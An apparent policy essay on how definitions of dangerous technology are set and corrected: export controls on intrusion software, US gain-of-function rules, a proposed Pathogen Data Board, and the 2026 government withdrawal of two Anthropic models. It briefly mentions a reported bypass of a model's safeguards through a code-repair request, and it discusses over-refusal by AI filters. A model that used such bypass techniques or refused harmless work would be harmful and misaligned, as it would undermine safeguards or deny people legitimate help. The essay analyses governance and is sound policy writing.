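The Wassenaar Arrangement shows how hard it can be to correct a definition that many parties share. Its members normally amend their control lists once a year, and only by consensus. In December 2013, the 41 members at the time added entries on "intrusion software", meaning programs designed to get past a device's defences and then take data or run someone else's instructions. European companies had sold such programs to governments that used them to spy on dissidents.

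The new entries covered systems for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Security researchers objected most to the inclusion of development technology. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it and sends the program to the company that has to repair the flaw. If the company was abroad, that report might now need an export licence.

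The Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft American rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo contest that awards prizes for finding flaws in phones. The bureau shelved the draft, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate.

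They agreed to only minor changes that year. In December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and narrowed the wording on software. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

The drafters had a reasonable target, but they defined it by a technique that both attackers and defenders use. Consulting more security researchers before the vote would probably have revealed the problem. After the vote, any one member could block a correction. If AI developers agreed on a minimum definition of dangerous biology, as Marshall and colleagues want, they would need a way to change it without every company's consent.

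The 2017 exemption is also hard to copy in a pretraining filter, because it depends on why someone is sharing the information and with whom. The same exploit text may appear in a bug report and in a criminal's message.

### The 2025 order and its replacement

A single government can change its rules faster, and American policy on risky biology has changed with each administration. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the Obama administration paused funding for certain experiments on flu and coronaviruses in 2014. The first Trump administration let the funding resume in 2017, with extra review for the riskiest work, and the Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024.

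Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research until the new policy was ready.

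The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, took 441 days. Meanwhile the NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some paused projects studied antibodies and were not directly connected with altering a pathogen.

The new policy contains some useful attempts at precision. It defines work with the "potential" for a dangerous result as work that experts would expect to produce that result with "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It also gives examples of serious harm, such as a surge of patients that stops hospitals from functioning properly.

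SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that some supporters of tighter rules feared the wording would make matters less clear. 虎嗅网 quoted one of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who thought the policy might be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist, expected it to discourage infectious-disease research generally.

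Officials must review the policy at least every four years, half as often as the Select Agent list is reviewed. The central review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. A project needed for a declared health emergency or critical to national security can get a decision within 30 days. But the policy gives scientists no way to appeal, and the 2025 order states that it creates no legal rights against the government.

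The policy is not yet fully working. It called for the review body within 90 days, by 18 October 2026, and for guidance from funding agencies within 120 days, by 17 November. Another passage in the U.S. Government document gives the agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH will not process the paused projects until both the guidance and the review body exist. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) dates the pause to June 2025, so it had lasted about 17 months by late November, when researchers were still waiting.

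Even if the new boundary is a good one, this is a bad way to treat the people subject to it. A scientist whose project was harmless under any reasonable reading lost more than a year, with no deadline to rely on and nobody neutral to ask.

### A Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues designed their proposal partly to prevent such delays, though they drew on a different case. The NIH generally requires scientists to protect individuals' genetic data, and committees of NIH employees decide who else may use it. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, obscure or intended to block unpopular lines of research, and have found it difficult or impossible to appeal.

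The proposed Pathogen Data Board would write and revise the rules for the five Biosecurity Data Levels. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Bloomfield and colleagues want an arbiter that is "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons", which rules out both security agencies and the NIH as the permanent authority. If Congress did not act, they would accept temporary rules from the NIH.

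| | Pathogen Data Board (proposed) | July 2026 research policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities | Seven kinds of result, plus a judgement about harm to society |
| Who decides | Institutional or regional committees, with the board taking the most worrying cases | Funding agencies, advised by a review body they set up |
| Deadline | Guaranteed | 90 days for the review body's advice, where practicable |
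| Appeal | To an independent body | None |
| Private work | Covered | Mostly left for later |

Before collecting a dataset, a scientist would classify it, ideally with a simple tool from the board. A committee would then check the classification by a fixed deadline. Someone who disagreed could appeal to an independent tribunal, as people already can with some decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency and the health department.

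The last row of the table matters most for AI because private companies train most of the leading models. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but the July 2026 policy still leaves the subject to a working group. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds the same gap in this year's rules on checking DNA orders and says Congress could close it with text that already exists.

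Bloomfield and colleagues criticise self-regulation but leave the initial decision to the scientist. Their answer to this objection depends on rules objective enough for a committee to catch a false classification easily. If the only standard were "reasonably anticipated", the scientist's own judgement would often prevail.

Another objection is that a new board could become as rigid as the systems it replaced. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions to refine them. A fixed timetable would help, though the *Brucella* case suggests that the law should also set a deadline for finishing each review.

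The board would govern new laboratory data, not the web pages and published papers that a language model's filter removes. Congress could extend its authority to those texts, or developers could agree to follow its categories. The board could not hear complaints about millions of documents, but it could decide whether a category such as viral vectors belonged in the definition.

### Changes that companies make alone

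At present the developer usually writes the harm definition, applies it, revises it and handles any complaints. This can work quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless biology questions within a week, and no government list that covered too much has ever been corrected that fast.

A safeguard can weaken just as quickly. SecureBio found that Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the restricted questions in early October 2026 and only about 80% a month later. As with Opus 5.5, the change came from blocks outside the model. Developers' published reports describe a model's safeguards at or just before release, so outsiders may learn of later changes only by repeating the tests.

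A company's decisions would be much easier to contest if it announced each change to its categories and gave a reason. It could also let scientists propose changes and could publish its replies. These steps would not make the company neutral, but if it kept rejecting good arguments, it would have to explain why in public.

### The government withdraws two models

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards with a letter that made it withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comments that a new rule would normally need.

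Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said these flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

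Rozenshtein summarises a much more serious account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The two sides were disputing much the same boundary as the Wassenaar members, since defenders, like attackers, look for flaws in code. Outsiders could not tell who was right without seeing the evidence.

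The legal basis was uncertain as well. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few named countries but restricted foreigners everywhere. The essay also argues that answering a prompt is probably not an export, because the user never receives the model's weights. Officials could in principle have put the models on a control list, but in 2025 the administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category for model weights.

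Anthropic would have been unlikely to win a formal appeal. Such appeals go to an under secretary of commerce, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the under secretary's superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, signed the letter. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Anthropic said it would comply and work to restore access.

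The US government first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, then lifted the export controls on 30 June. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that the company acknowledged the classifier might produce more false alarms.

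The dispute ended in 18 days, faster than most appeals, but two parties negotiated the new boundary in private. Programmers whose harmless requests the new classifier would refuse had no say, and the government published no standard that another developer could follow.

Later rules have not filled that gap. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says officials reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

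Both sides of the argument about government power have reason to want a better process. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write standards and a procedure. A security agency could then give secret evidence to a judge or a cleared panel, and the developer could make its case to someone other than the agency.

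### What an appeal can change after training

A successful appeal against a pretraining filter may change nothing until the developer next trains a model from scratch.

Suppose a developer finalizes its training collection every January and releases the resulting model in September. Scientists can discover a gap only after the release. If they win their appeal by December, the next collection can include the missing papers, and users get a corrected model the following September. If the decision comes a few weeks later, in February, users wait two years instead of one.

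Guaranteed deadlines for appeals should therefore match the training schedule. Publishing the categories and the expected removals in each field a few months before the collection is final would be better still, because people could object while changes were easy to make. Frequent releases are not enough, because a company may build several versions of a model on the same pretraining, and all of them will have the same gap.

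Developers can sometimes restore knowledge sooner by training a finished model further on the missing text. Retraining a filtered model takes few resources, which makes filters a weaker defense against attackers but suggests that developers could correct over-inclusion fairly easily. Correcting a large commercial model would take more work because the company would also have to repeat its refusal training and safety tests.

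Restoring one author's paper would rarely make a noticeable difference to a model, because it learns most subjects from many documents. Appeals about a whole category or field are more worthwhile, and professional societies may be better placed to bring them than individual authors.

Complaints that a filter left in dangerous material need a hearing before training, while complaints that it removed too much can more safely wait. Mistakes of the first kind are harder to correct after training, because later safeguards may only hide what the model has learned, and no ruling can change copies of an open-weight model that users already have.

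That is an argument for leaving doubtful material out at first and restoring it when someone makes a good case. It holds only if the developer keeps the removed documents, records which category each one fell under, and sets a date for deciding whether to put them back.
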